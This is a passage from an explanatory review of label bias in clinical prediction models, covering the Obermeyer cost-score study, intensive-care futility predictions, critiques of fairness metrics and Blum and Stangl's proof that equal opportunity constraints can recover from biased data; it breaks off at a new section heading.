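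If the inputs do not reveal group membership, the model has to give both patients the same score. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tests on images how much it matters whether the inputs reveal the group. To simulate underdiagnosis, the researchers randomly relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. They trained models on the correct and the altered labels, and tested all of them on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a patient's group was hard to recognise from the images (an AUC below 0.9 for predicting the group). The model could learn what the disease looked like from the correctly labelled group and apply it to the other. As the groups became easier to tell apart, performance fell more for the underdiagnosed group.

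*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares wrong labels with a shortage of data. Changing 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative increased unfairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did, and particularly lowered the group's true positive rate.

Both experiments changed labels at random among positive cases. Real diagnostic errors are probably less random, so they may be harder for a model to overcome with correct labels from another group. The researchers could detect the damage only because they had the correct labels.

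### Predicting what doctors did

Some models predict a decision rather than a disease. Hospital admission, for example, depends on both how ill a patient is and what the doctor decides. A model trained on past admissions will learn any tendency to admit one group less readily.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Both used the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and urgency score, but only one also used race. Adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. Both networks had an AUC of about 0.84, so comparing their overall performance would not have revealed these shifts.

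The predictions fit what happened at the hospital. Among the matched emergency patients there, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues found that doctors admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients. The records do not show whether Black patients needed admission less often or needed it and did not get it. Past admissions may be the right outcome for forecasting how many beds a hospital will need, but a model trained on them to help doctors decide whom to admit may repeat any unequal treatment in those records.

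### A score that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example of label bias is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care programmes. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers rarely have for a commercial product. By industry estimates, health systems applied scores of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

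The programme offered patients with complex needs extra help, including a team of nurses and additional primary care appointments. It was expensive, so health systems wanted to give places to the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

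The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its developer had trained it to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
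| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for both groups when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

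The score could predict cost accurately but misjudge need because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport problems and the demands of work or childcare made it harder for some patients to get care. Mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients may also have contributed. The study did not measure how much each factor contributed.

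This is similar to when a model misses the patients whom doctors missed. Illness that did not lead to care did not produce high costs for the model to predict, or many claims to use in predicting them.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without this difference in illness. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase indicates the size of the bias but does not predict what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only estimate, and did not move sicker White patients up from below the threshold.

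As Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum, which developed the score, called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. But the study had examined which patients the hospital actually enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of them, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors' judgment therefore did little to correct the score at this hospital.

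### Whether a fairness constraint would have helped

Gulamali and colleagues' 2023 preprint cites the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as evidence that a cost model underestimated Black patients' needs "even after fairness-based optimization strategies". Obermeyer and colleagues examined an existing score, found that it was nearly calibrated for cost in both Black and White patients, and then trained new models to predict different outcomes. They did not train or adjust any model with a fairness constraint, so although the preprint's claim may be a reasonable inference, their study did not test it. The 2025 journal version describes the finding more accurately, saying that models predicted costs equally well for both groups.

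The study's figures suggest that a constraint on calibration for cost would have changed little. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs were only about 4% higher than White patients', so a correction would have raised Black patients' scores only slightly.

Demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group, would have made the unfairness worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment. Parity would have cut their places by about a third, although they were already sicker than White patients with the same score.

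The effect of an equal-opportunity constraint is harder to predict because the article does not report what share of high-cost patients the score identified in each group. Such a constraint would have counted only patients whose care was expensive, leaving out those who needed care but received little of it.

### Changing what the model predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs, again without race, but predicted different outcomes. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would need care that year. The table describes the top 3% of patients according to each model.

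| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients with high costs and many illnesses, but the share of Black patients among those identified was nearly twice as high with the model that predicted chronic conditions as with the one that predicted total cost. In a later reanalysis with their own method, AEquity, Gulamali and colleagues also favoured chronic conditions as the outcome to predict.

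The developer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the developer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The inputs and training method stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the choice of outcome caused most of the problem. The comparison measured whom the score would select, not what happened to those patients afterwards.

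A better outcome to predict is not always available. The hospital already had information on chronic conditions, so the researchers could replace cost with something closer to need. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens point out that this solution may not work for untested patients. For these patients, the developers have already chosen the right disease but lack the test results.

Recorded chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of illness, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. If doctors left more conditions undiagnosed in Black patients than in White patients, the true difference in illness at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded difference of 4.8 conditions against 3.8. A model trained to predict recorded conditions would then still underestimate Black patients' needs, though probably by less than one trained to predict cost.

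## When the data are accurate but the inequality they record is unjust

Suppose a data set includes every patient and every recorded outcome is correct. Group B may still have worse outcomes because its members live in damp housing, breathe dirtier air or depend on hospitals with too few nurses. These are examples of structural inequities, which are lasting, avoidable differences that result from how institutions work rather than from any one decision. Even if a model predicts the effects of these conditions accurately for every group, people may still object to how a hospital uses the predictions.

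Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, divide "biased data" into two kinds. Statistical bias arises when data leave people out or measure them inaccurately. Societal bias, like Suresh and Guttag's historical bias, is present when accurate data record objectionable social structures. For example, courts often measure crime by arrests, which overstate crime in groups that the police target. Perfect measurement would remove this statistical bias, but the figures would still reflect social conditions and past choices about what to treat as a crime. Mitchell and colleagues think societal bias may call for different data collection or may have no technical solution.

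### Deaths under actual care and under ideal care

Paulus and Kent give the example of intensive-care doctors who use a predicted risk of death to judge whether further treatment is futile. A model cannot easily separate the effects of illness from those of poor care when certain kinds of patients mostly go to certain hospitals.

Suppose two hospitals treat equally ill patients. At the well-staffed hospital 60% of them die, and at the understaffed one 80% die.

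| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated at the well-staffed hospital | 90% | 20% |
| Share treated at the understaffed hospital | 10% | 80% |
| Overall death rate | 62% | 76% |

A model without data on which hospital is treating a patient, but which can infer the patient's group, perhaps from address or insurance, will estimate the risk at 62% for group A and 76% for group B. Both figures are correct averages. If doctors consider withdrawing treatment when the estimated risk is above 75%, they will consider it for everyone in group B and nobody in group A. They will consider it even for group B patients at the well-staffed hospital, whose actual risk is 60%, the same as anyone else's there.

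The predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors withdraw treatment from half of group B's patients, and all of those patients die, the group's death rate rises from 76% to 88%. A model trained on the new records will estimate the risk at 88% and appear well calibrated.

Adding the hospital to the inputs would give patients at the same hospital the same score. But everyone at the understaffed hospital would then have an estimated risk of 80%, so four fifths of group B would still be above the threshold. The model could instead predict death under ideal care, the target Paulus and Kent prefer. If care at the well-staffed hospital is taken as ideal, every patient's risk is 60%, and nobody is above the threshold.

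Tal explains the difference in causal terms. A patient's characteristics affect the actual outcome both directly and through the treatment the patient gets. As in the pneumonia case, a model can therefore match every label in an error-free data set and still be inaccurate for the decision it is meant to support.

Nobody observes deaths under ideal care, so researchers who use the ideal-care target have to estimate them. The estimate of 60% is right only if patients at the two hospitals are equally ill. It is also debatable whether a prediction should assume ideal care or the care the patient will actually get. If a patient cannot be moved and staffing will not improve in time, the patient's actual risk is 80%, and a family deciding whether to continue a painful treatment has good reason to ask for that figure. But calling treatment futile implies that the illness is beyond help, which is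 false for patients who would survive with better care.

Doctors could use both estimates if each came with a clear statement of the care it assumes. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* defends counterfactual predictions for a similar reason. People who disagree about a moral commitment cannot settle the dispute with predictions that already reflect it, but predictions of what would happen under a stated alternative can give both sides reasons they accept.

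### Whether to treat groups as equal

The ideal-care target requires an assumption about something nobody has observed. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that every fairness method depends on such an assumption. They distinguish the qualities a decision should ideally depend on (the "construct space") from the available measurements (the "observed space"). In the care programme from the first section, the construct is need, and the observations are diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier visits.

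One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measured difference between any two people is almost the same as the real difference. Decisions are then fair if they treat people with similar records similarly, although a yes-or-no decision can never be perfectly fair in this sense, because two nearly identical people may fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The alternative, "we're all equal", is that the relevant quality has almost the same distribution in every group. If this is true, giving every group similar decisions avoids discrimination. If it is false, doing so discriminates against the group with the stronger claim.

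Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal" that fits accurate data about an unjust inequality. In this reading, the groups differ, but decision makers should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. A college might take this view of applicants from poor schools.

This reading is sensible in the intensive-care example. Group B's higher death rate comes from its hospitals, so doctors should not count it against individual patients. In the care programme, the same reading does harm. If bad housing has made group B sicker, treating its members as if they were as healthy as group A's would deny them places they need. Disadvantage makes a college applicant look less qualified, but it can give a patient a stronger claim to care. A developer therefore has to know how an injustice affects the particular decision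 before ignoring the difference it produced.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the framework for defining structural bias and non-discrimination by comparison with a construct space that nobody can know. Friedler and colleagues agree that nobody can observe this space, so they ask researchers to state their assumptions openly. The objection is weaker for some medical constructs, since laboratory results can provide independent evidence of illness, as they did in the study of the cost score. It still applies to how healthy a patient would have been in better housing, which no laboratory test can measure.

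### Metrics that a perfect predictor satisfies

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a test of whether a fairness metric allows existing inequality. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that predicted every recorded outcome without error would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration all meet this definition. Of 20 metrics from a 2018 review, they count 13 as bias preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without using race or sex.

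In the intensive-care example, 80 of every 100 patients at the understaffed hospital die, and a perfect predictor would flag all 80. About 20 of those 80 would have survived at the other hospital. The predictor would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so withdrawing treatment from those 20 would not violate any bias-preserving metric.

Wachter and colleagues connect this problem to European Union law on indirect discrimination. The law prohibits neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law also aims to change the conditions that keep groups unequal. Using a bias-preserving metric where a significant, unjustified disparity is already established could therefore give a claimant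 initial evidence of discrimination, and the developer or user would then have to justify the disparity. Such metrics may create legal risk, but this argument does not make them unlawful in themselves, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that courts have not yet established a general duty to dismantle inequality.

They call the remaining metrics, such as demographic parity, "bias transforming", because using one requires an explicit decision about which differences between groups the system should keep. Using them can also cause harm. If a bank lends to the same share of each group even though one group has lower wages, more of that group's members may go bankrupt.

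The perfect-predictor test cannot distinguish an unjust difference in treatment from a difference in need that deserves a response. A perfect predictor of lung cancer would "preserve" the higher rate among Black men in the United States, and a health service that used it would screen more of them. Wachter and colleagues demand that someone justify the differences a system preserves. That demand is more useful than the label "bias preserving", because the differences would be easy to justify in cancer screening and hard to justify in withdrawing intensive care.

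### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Some philosophers doubt that most statistical criteria measure fairness at all. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who are each given a coin at random and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. This is the best possible prediction, and it takes no account of the room.

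| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, calibration, even though heads are equally common in both rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, since a clearly fair algorithm can violate all of them at once. This goes further than the conflict between criteria described earlier, which arises only when outcome rates differ.

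Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair. Hedden also lists ways in which the rooms differ from social groups. For example, a person's room has no effect on their coin.

That difference matters in intensive care. The model that estimated risks of 62% and 76% is calibrated in both groups, so it passes the one statistical test of fairness that Hedden does not reject. But patients in group B are more likely to be treated at the understaffed hospital because of their group, and the resulting deaths raise the score of everyone in the group. Hedden holds that an algorithm is unfair to people because of their group only if their membership causes or explains how it treats them, and here it does. His argument gives good reason not to infer unfairness from unequal error rates alone, but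 it does not show that this model is fair.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, which holds that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Intensive care supports this view, because a prediction of death can lead a doctor to stop the treatment that keeps the patient alive, while a prediction about a coin does not affect how it lands.

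### Judging decisions by their consequences

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that an algorithm should treat borderline cases alike in every group, whatever this does to average error rates. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review by Coots, Linn, Goel and colleagues, develops a consequentialist approach for medicine, which judges an algorithm by how its decisions affect people's lives.

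Coots and colleagues' main example is CT screening for lung cancer. Screening can find cancer early, but it can also lead to false alarms, anxiety and invasive biopsies. They treat a risk of 2% as the point at which the expected benefits of screening equal the harms. They then use data from a large American screening trial to calculate how far each group's threshold would have to move to equalise screening rates or the share of cancers missed.

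| Group | Share above 2% risk | Threshold for equal screening rates | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for missing about 15% of cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

If screening rates were equal across groups, doctors would not screen Black patients with risks between 2% and 2.6%, who would benefit on average, and would screen Hispanic and Asian patients with risks between 1.2% and 2%, who would be worse off on average. Equalising the share of cancers missed would also leave unscreened some Black and White patients who would benefit, and lead doctors to screen some Hispanic and Asian patients whose risk is below 2%.

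Researchers attribute the higher rates of lung cancer among Black men partly to greater exposure to carcinogens and poorer access to care. These causes may well be unjust, but an accurate risk score leads to more screening for the people they have harmed. This is strong evidence that a model need not hide or reverse every unjust difference in its data.

The approach is less convincing when injustice affects the benefit itself. Some screening models predict the years of life a patient would gain. Suppose screening prevents one death per 100 people in each group, and each survivor lives another 20 years in group A but, because of poverty, only 15 in group B. The expected gain per person screened is 0.20 years in group A and 0.15 in group B. A programme that ranks patients by this measure will put group A first because group B's members die younger. Coots and colleagues discuss this concern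 as a form of label bias.

The care that follows a test raises a similar problem. If group B's hospitals cannot operate promptly when a scan finds cancer, screening helps their patients less. A calculation based on actual care would then support less screening for group B, just as actual death rates made intensive care look futile.

A consequentialist can respond by giving more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights is difficult when people hold different values, but they think it is often feasible and that it is better to face the trade-offs openly.

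### When patient and clinician want the same thing

Paulus and Kent distinguish polar from non-polar decisions on the grounds that questions of fairness arise when people have competing claims, rather than when they seek the best way to reach a shared goal. A decision is positively polar if the people being scored want a high score, as when a hospital rations organs, and negatively polar if they want a low one, as when officials screen families for child abuse or commit people to psychiatric care. A decision about taking a statin is non-polar.

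Paulus and Kent want developers to deal with both bias and fairness for polar decisions, but consider an unbiased model sufficient for non-polar ones. They argue that leaving out race when it improves the predictions will lead to worse decisions for every group, especially minorities.

An analysis of diabetes screening by Coots and colleagues supports this claim but suggests the effect can be small. They trained two models on about 18,000 American adults, one with race and ethnicity as an input and one without. The model without them underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. Yet both models gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and most of the other people were so close to the threshold that they had little to gain or lose. Including race and ethnicity increased a simplified measure of benefit by only 0.2%.

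Label bias is a more serious test of the claim that an unbiased model is sufficient. Paulus and Kent count it as bias, so they do not claim that accurately predicting the records is always enough. But in intensive care, even when the doctor and the family want the same thing for the patient, a model that accurately predicts recorded deaths can lead them to stop treatment too soon. The claim holds only after someone has chosen the right target, and here that choice involves a judgment about what care the patient is owed.

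The same difficulty arises in deciding what lung function is normal. If pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of many people in a group, a standard specific to that group will treat some of the damage as normal. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that a European and an American professional society endorsed lung function equations in 2023 that no longer use race. By one estimate, the change has improved early diagnosis of lung disease in Black patients. The review also reports warnings that removing race can make disparities worse where race is a strong predictor.

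A decision about a shared resource can be polar or non-polar, depending on whether the resource is scarce. If an intensive-care bed is free, a patient and doctor can use a prediction to decide together whether further treatment is worthwhile. If someone else is waiting for the bed, the same prediction helps decide which patient gets it, and an accurate prediction may then favour the better-off patient.

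Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness as an afterthought*, imagine a new COVID outbreak in which models recommend more aggressive care for wealthier patients because they were healthier beforehand and are predicted to do better. Some developers want to give poor and homeless patients extra weight because past injustice worsened their prognosis. Others want to apply the same rule to everyone, and a third group wants to favour essential workers. More accurate predictions would not settle this disagreement. Banja and colleagues conclude that developers and clinicians must work with the people affected to decide what fairness requires in each use.

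In kidney disease, one estimate serves both kinds of decision. Doctors use estimated kidney function to diagnose disease and choose drug doses, where accuracy benefits the patient, but also to decide whom to consider for a scarce transplant. Older equations adjusted for race, giving Black patients higher estimates than otherwise similar White patients, which lowered Black patients' priority for transplants. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites research that found these estimates too high. Coots and colleagues argue that the estimates were largely accurate and that dropping the adjustment made Black patients appear sicker than they were, risking wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

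If the old estimates were too high, correcting them improves decisions about both transplants and other care. If they were accurate, lowering them to improve access to transplants would make other care worse. A newer equation partly removes this trade-off by replacing race with cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood, and its estimates are approximately calibrated. Policymakers would still have to decide whether a healthier Black patient should ever receive a kidney before a sicker White patient, and Coots and colleagues want them to do so openly rather than hide the decision in an estimate of kidney function.

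### Whether the fault lies in the model, its use or the health system

The argument for blaming the model is that its developers choose what it predicts. A futility model that predicts death under actual care is a poor guide to whether treatment could help, however accurate it is. Blaming society would excuse a mistake that the developers could have avoided. This argument is convincing when researchers can estimate a better target. It does not apply to a lung cancer score that correctly identifies who needs screening.

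The argument for blaming how a prediction is used is that the same prediction can help or harm. A hospital could respond to a 76% risk of death by withdrawing treatment or by sending a specialist. Hedden therefore separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of the decisions based on it. *Beyond Bias and Discrimination* (Tiribelli, 2023) describes an account of fairness that includes an equal right to justification, under which patients could find out how an algorithm classified them and contest the result. On this view, a hospital owes its patients reasons for a decision, and an accurate score is not a sufficient reason. But developers often know how customers will use their product, so they share responsibility for foreseeable harm.

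The case for blaming the health system is that the injustice existed before the model and would continue without it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that fairness metrics can measure how decisions are distributed among people but not whether any of the available options is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses non-comparative complaints, which do not depend on how anyone else was treated. If both groups depended equally on the understaffed hospital, the gap between them would vanish, but patients would still die for lack of nurses.

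Hedden compares the problem to one faced by a city that charges drivers to reduce traffic. If the charge is hard on poor people, the city can keep it and cut their income tax, so that each policy addresses the problem it is suited to. Hedden accepts that such reforms may be politically impossible or beyond the power of whoever designs the algorithm. In that case, there can be good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

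In the intensive-care example, 60 in every 100 of group B's patients would die if they all received the well-staffed hospital's care. Because most go to the understaffed hospital, 76 die, and this rises to 88 when doctors act on the model's predictions. The model and its use together cause the last 12 deaths, which either a better target or a rule against using the score to withdraw treatment would prevent. The 16 additional deaths from understaffing would occur even without the model, and only better care could prevent them.

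## When fairness constraints do correct for biased data

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for bias that comes from the records rather than from the conditions they describe. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that, under certain assumptions, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on biased data is also the most accurate model for the true outcomes. Under these assumptions, the constraint can remove residual unfairness even though it is applied to recorded outcomes. It also makes the model's predictions more accurate, whereas fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy.

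### How equal opportunity can recover the best model

Blum and Stangl assume that the data on group A are correct and that the data on group B have one or both of two faults. In under-representation, some of group B's ill patients are missing from the data (healthy patients may be missing too). In biased labelling, some of group B's ill patients are recorded as healthy. They also assume that every ill patient in group B has the same probability of being missing and the same probability of being mislabelled.

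They also assume that the most accurate possible model, which flags everyone with a risk above 50%, flags the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, whatever the patients' inputs. These assumptions imply that the disease is equally common in the two groups.

Suppose a third of each group is at high risk, with an 80% chance of having the disease, and everyone else has a 20% chance. Doctors diagnose every ill patient in group A but miss a random half of those in group B, and the missed patients are labeled healthy in the data.

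| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 1,000 | 300 |
| High-risk patients who are ill | 800 | 240 |
| High-risk patients with a diagnosis | 800 | 120 |
| Low-risk patients | 2,000 | 600 |
| Low-risk patients who are ill | 400 | 120 |
| Low-risk patients with a diagnosis | 400 | 60 |

The best model flags the high-risk patients in both groups. But only 40% of group B's high-risk patients have a diagnosis, so an ordinary model that can tell the groups apart will flag nobody in group B and miss all 360 ill patients there. Judged by the records, flagging the group's 300 high-risk patients would add a net 60 errors, because it would find 120 recorded cases but raise 180 apparent false alarms.

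With an equal opportunity constraint, the model can flag nobody in group B only if it also flags nobody in group A. Doing so would add 600 errors in group A (800 missed recorded cases minus 200 avoided false alarms) and remove only 60 in group B. Flagging the high-risk patients in both groups produces fewer errors and satisfies the constraint, since the recorded true positive rate is 67% in each (800 of 1,200 and 120 of 180). The model then also finds 67% of the patients in group B who are actually ill (240 of 360).

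The general proof starts from any model that satisfies the constraint on the biased data. If the model misses some patients in a group whom the best model flags, and flags others in that group whom the best model does not, then reducing both kinds of mistake together can lower the recorded error without changing the recorded true positive rate. This continues until the model makes only one kind of mistake, flagging either too few patients or too many, by the same amount in both groups. Its recorded error then lies on a straight line between the best model's recorded error and that of flagging nobody (or everybody), so the error is lowest at one end of the line.

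The best model therefore wins if it has fewer recorded errors than either extreme. Let r be group B's share of all patients, η the best model's error rate, β₊ and β₋ the shares of group B's ill and healthy patients who remain in the data, and ν the share of the remaining ill patients who count as healthy. The conditions are

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

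The first condition rules out flagging nobody, and the second rules out flagging everybody. Both hold if the best model is wrong for less than a third of all patients and group B makes up at most a quarter of them, even if nearly all of group B's ill patients are missing or mislabelled. In the example, the first condition fails once group B makes up more than three quarters of all patients. The constrained model then flags nobody, which satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rate is zero in both groups.

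Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the theorem to cases where the best model's error rate varies from patient to patient, as long as it stays below a limit and the disease is equally common in both groups. Both versions weight missed cases and false alarms equally. Doctors seldom weight them equally, which is why they may prescribe a statin at a risk of 7.5%.

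### Why the recorded true positive rate can be correct

The theorem depends on the recorded true positive rate being right even though the records are wrong. For a group g, let Y = 1 if a patient is ill, L = 1 if the data record the illness, and Ŷ = 1 if the model flags the patient. Assume that every recorded case is real. Assume also that, among the group's ill patients, the chance of being on record is the same number, s, whether or not the model flags them. Then

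recorded true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = 1, g)

= P(Ŷ = 1 and L = 1 | Y = 1, g) / P(L = 1 | Y = 1, g)

= s × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g) / s

= P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g),

which is the actual true positive rate. The second line uses the assumption that everyone with a recorded illness is ill, and the third uses independence. Because s cancels out, it can be 100% in one group and 50% in the other.

Sharma and Deshpande conclude that, under Blum and Stangl's kinds of bias, exactly the same models satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data as on the true data, so a developer who equalises the recorded rates also equalises the actual ones. The proof works for any model, good or bad, and does not require the disease to be equally common in both groups.

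However, equal rates do not guarantee that the model is the best one. If the groups differ in their mix of risks, the best model may violate equal opportunity even on perfect data. In the earlier covariate shift example, the error-free model had true positive rates of 50% and 80%, so the constraint would have excluded it.

False diagnoses also break the proof. If a share f of recorded cases are really healthy, then

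recorded true positive rate = (1 − f) × true positive rate + f × false positive rate.

A model with an actual true positive rate of 80% and an actual false positive rate of 10% will have a recorded true positive rate of 73% if one in ten recorded cases is false. If doctors overdiagnose only one group, a model with the same actual rates in both groups will seem to have a 7-percentage-point gap in true positive rates.

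### Why other constraints lack this protection

Equalised odds also compares false positive rates, which even random missed diagnoses distort, as described earlier. If a share q of the patients recorded as healthy are in fact ill, then

recorded false positive rate = (1 − q) × false positive rate + q × true positive rate.

In the example, the best model flags 11% of healthy patients in each group (200 of 1,800 and 60 of 540). But group B's records show 180 false alarms among 720 patients without a diagnosis (25%), so equalised odds rules out this model. A more accurate model would not solve the problem. Blum and Stangl point out that even a perfect model, with no false positives in group A, could not match that rate on group B's records without missing some recorded cases.

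If the missed patients were absent from the data instead of counted as healthy, group B's recorded false positive rate would be correct, at 60 of 540. Equalised odds would then work under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

Demographic parity, by contrast, is unaffected by wrong labels because it ignores outcomes, and the best model in the example satisfies it by flagging a third of each group. But missing patients can distort it. If half of group B's ill patients were missing from the data, the best model would flag only 180 of the remaining 720 patients, or 25%. To reach a third, it would also have to flag 60 low-risk patients.

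| Does the best model satisfy the constraint on the biased data? | Ill patients counted as healthy at random | Ill patients missing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | No | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Yes | No |

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity as a correction for wrong labels. This appears to be a mistake, because changing labels does not change whom the best model flags. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity are robust to random mislabelling of a disadvantaged group's qualified members, but equalised odds is not.

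Requiring equal calibration works less well. In the example, a recorded risk of 40% means a true risk of 80% in group B but 40% in group A. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that enforcing equal calibration on data with label bias necessarily leaves groups miscalibrated against the true labels.

### Reweighting the patients who were tested

As described earlier, an equal opportunity constraint on tested patients can create a gap among patients as a whole. Kallus and Zhou show that developers can still satisfy the constraint in the target population if they weight the tested patients first. Each patient's weight is

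P(T = 1 | x, a) / P(Z = 1 | x, a),

where x is the patient's inputs, a the group, T = 1 means belonging to the target population and Z = 1 means having a known outcome. If the model will apply to everyone, the weight is simply 1 divided by the chance that a patient with that record is tested.

The method requires the inputs and group membership of people in the target population, but not their outcomes. It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, testing is unrelated to illness. The weighted true positive rate among tested patients then equals the true positive rate in the target population (Kallus and Zhou, Proposition 6).

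In Group B of the earlier censoring example, for instance, doctors tested all the high scorers but few of the others, and the hospital has records for everyone.

| Score | Patients | Tested | Weight | Ill patients found | Weighted number ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240 | 60 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 105 | 35 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| High | 60 | 60 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

A model that flags only high scorers catches 30 of the 50 known cases, or 60%. Weighting corrects this rate to 30 of 100, or 30%, so a developer can see that group B needs a lower threshold.

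The weighted estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about testing. If every untested patient was healthy, the unweighted figure of 60% would be right and the weighting would have added 50 cases that did not exist. Very large weights also make the estimate unstable, because a few patients determine the result. Kallus and Zhou capped the weights at 10 in their stop-and-frisk study.

Weights that depend only on group membership do not help, because multiplying every weight in a group by the same number leaves the group's true positive rate unchanged. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reviews 35 studies. Ten of them changed the data before training, and most of these rebalanced the proportions of subgroups. Rebalancing gives a small group more influence, but by itself it does not restore the kinds of patients missing from that group.

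### Reweighting wrong labels

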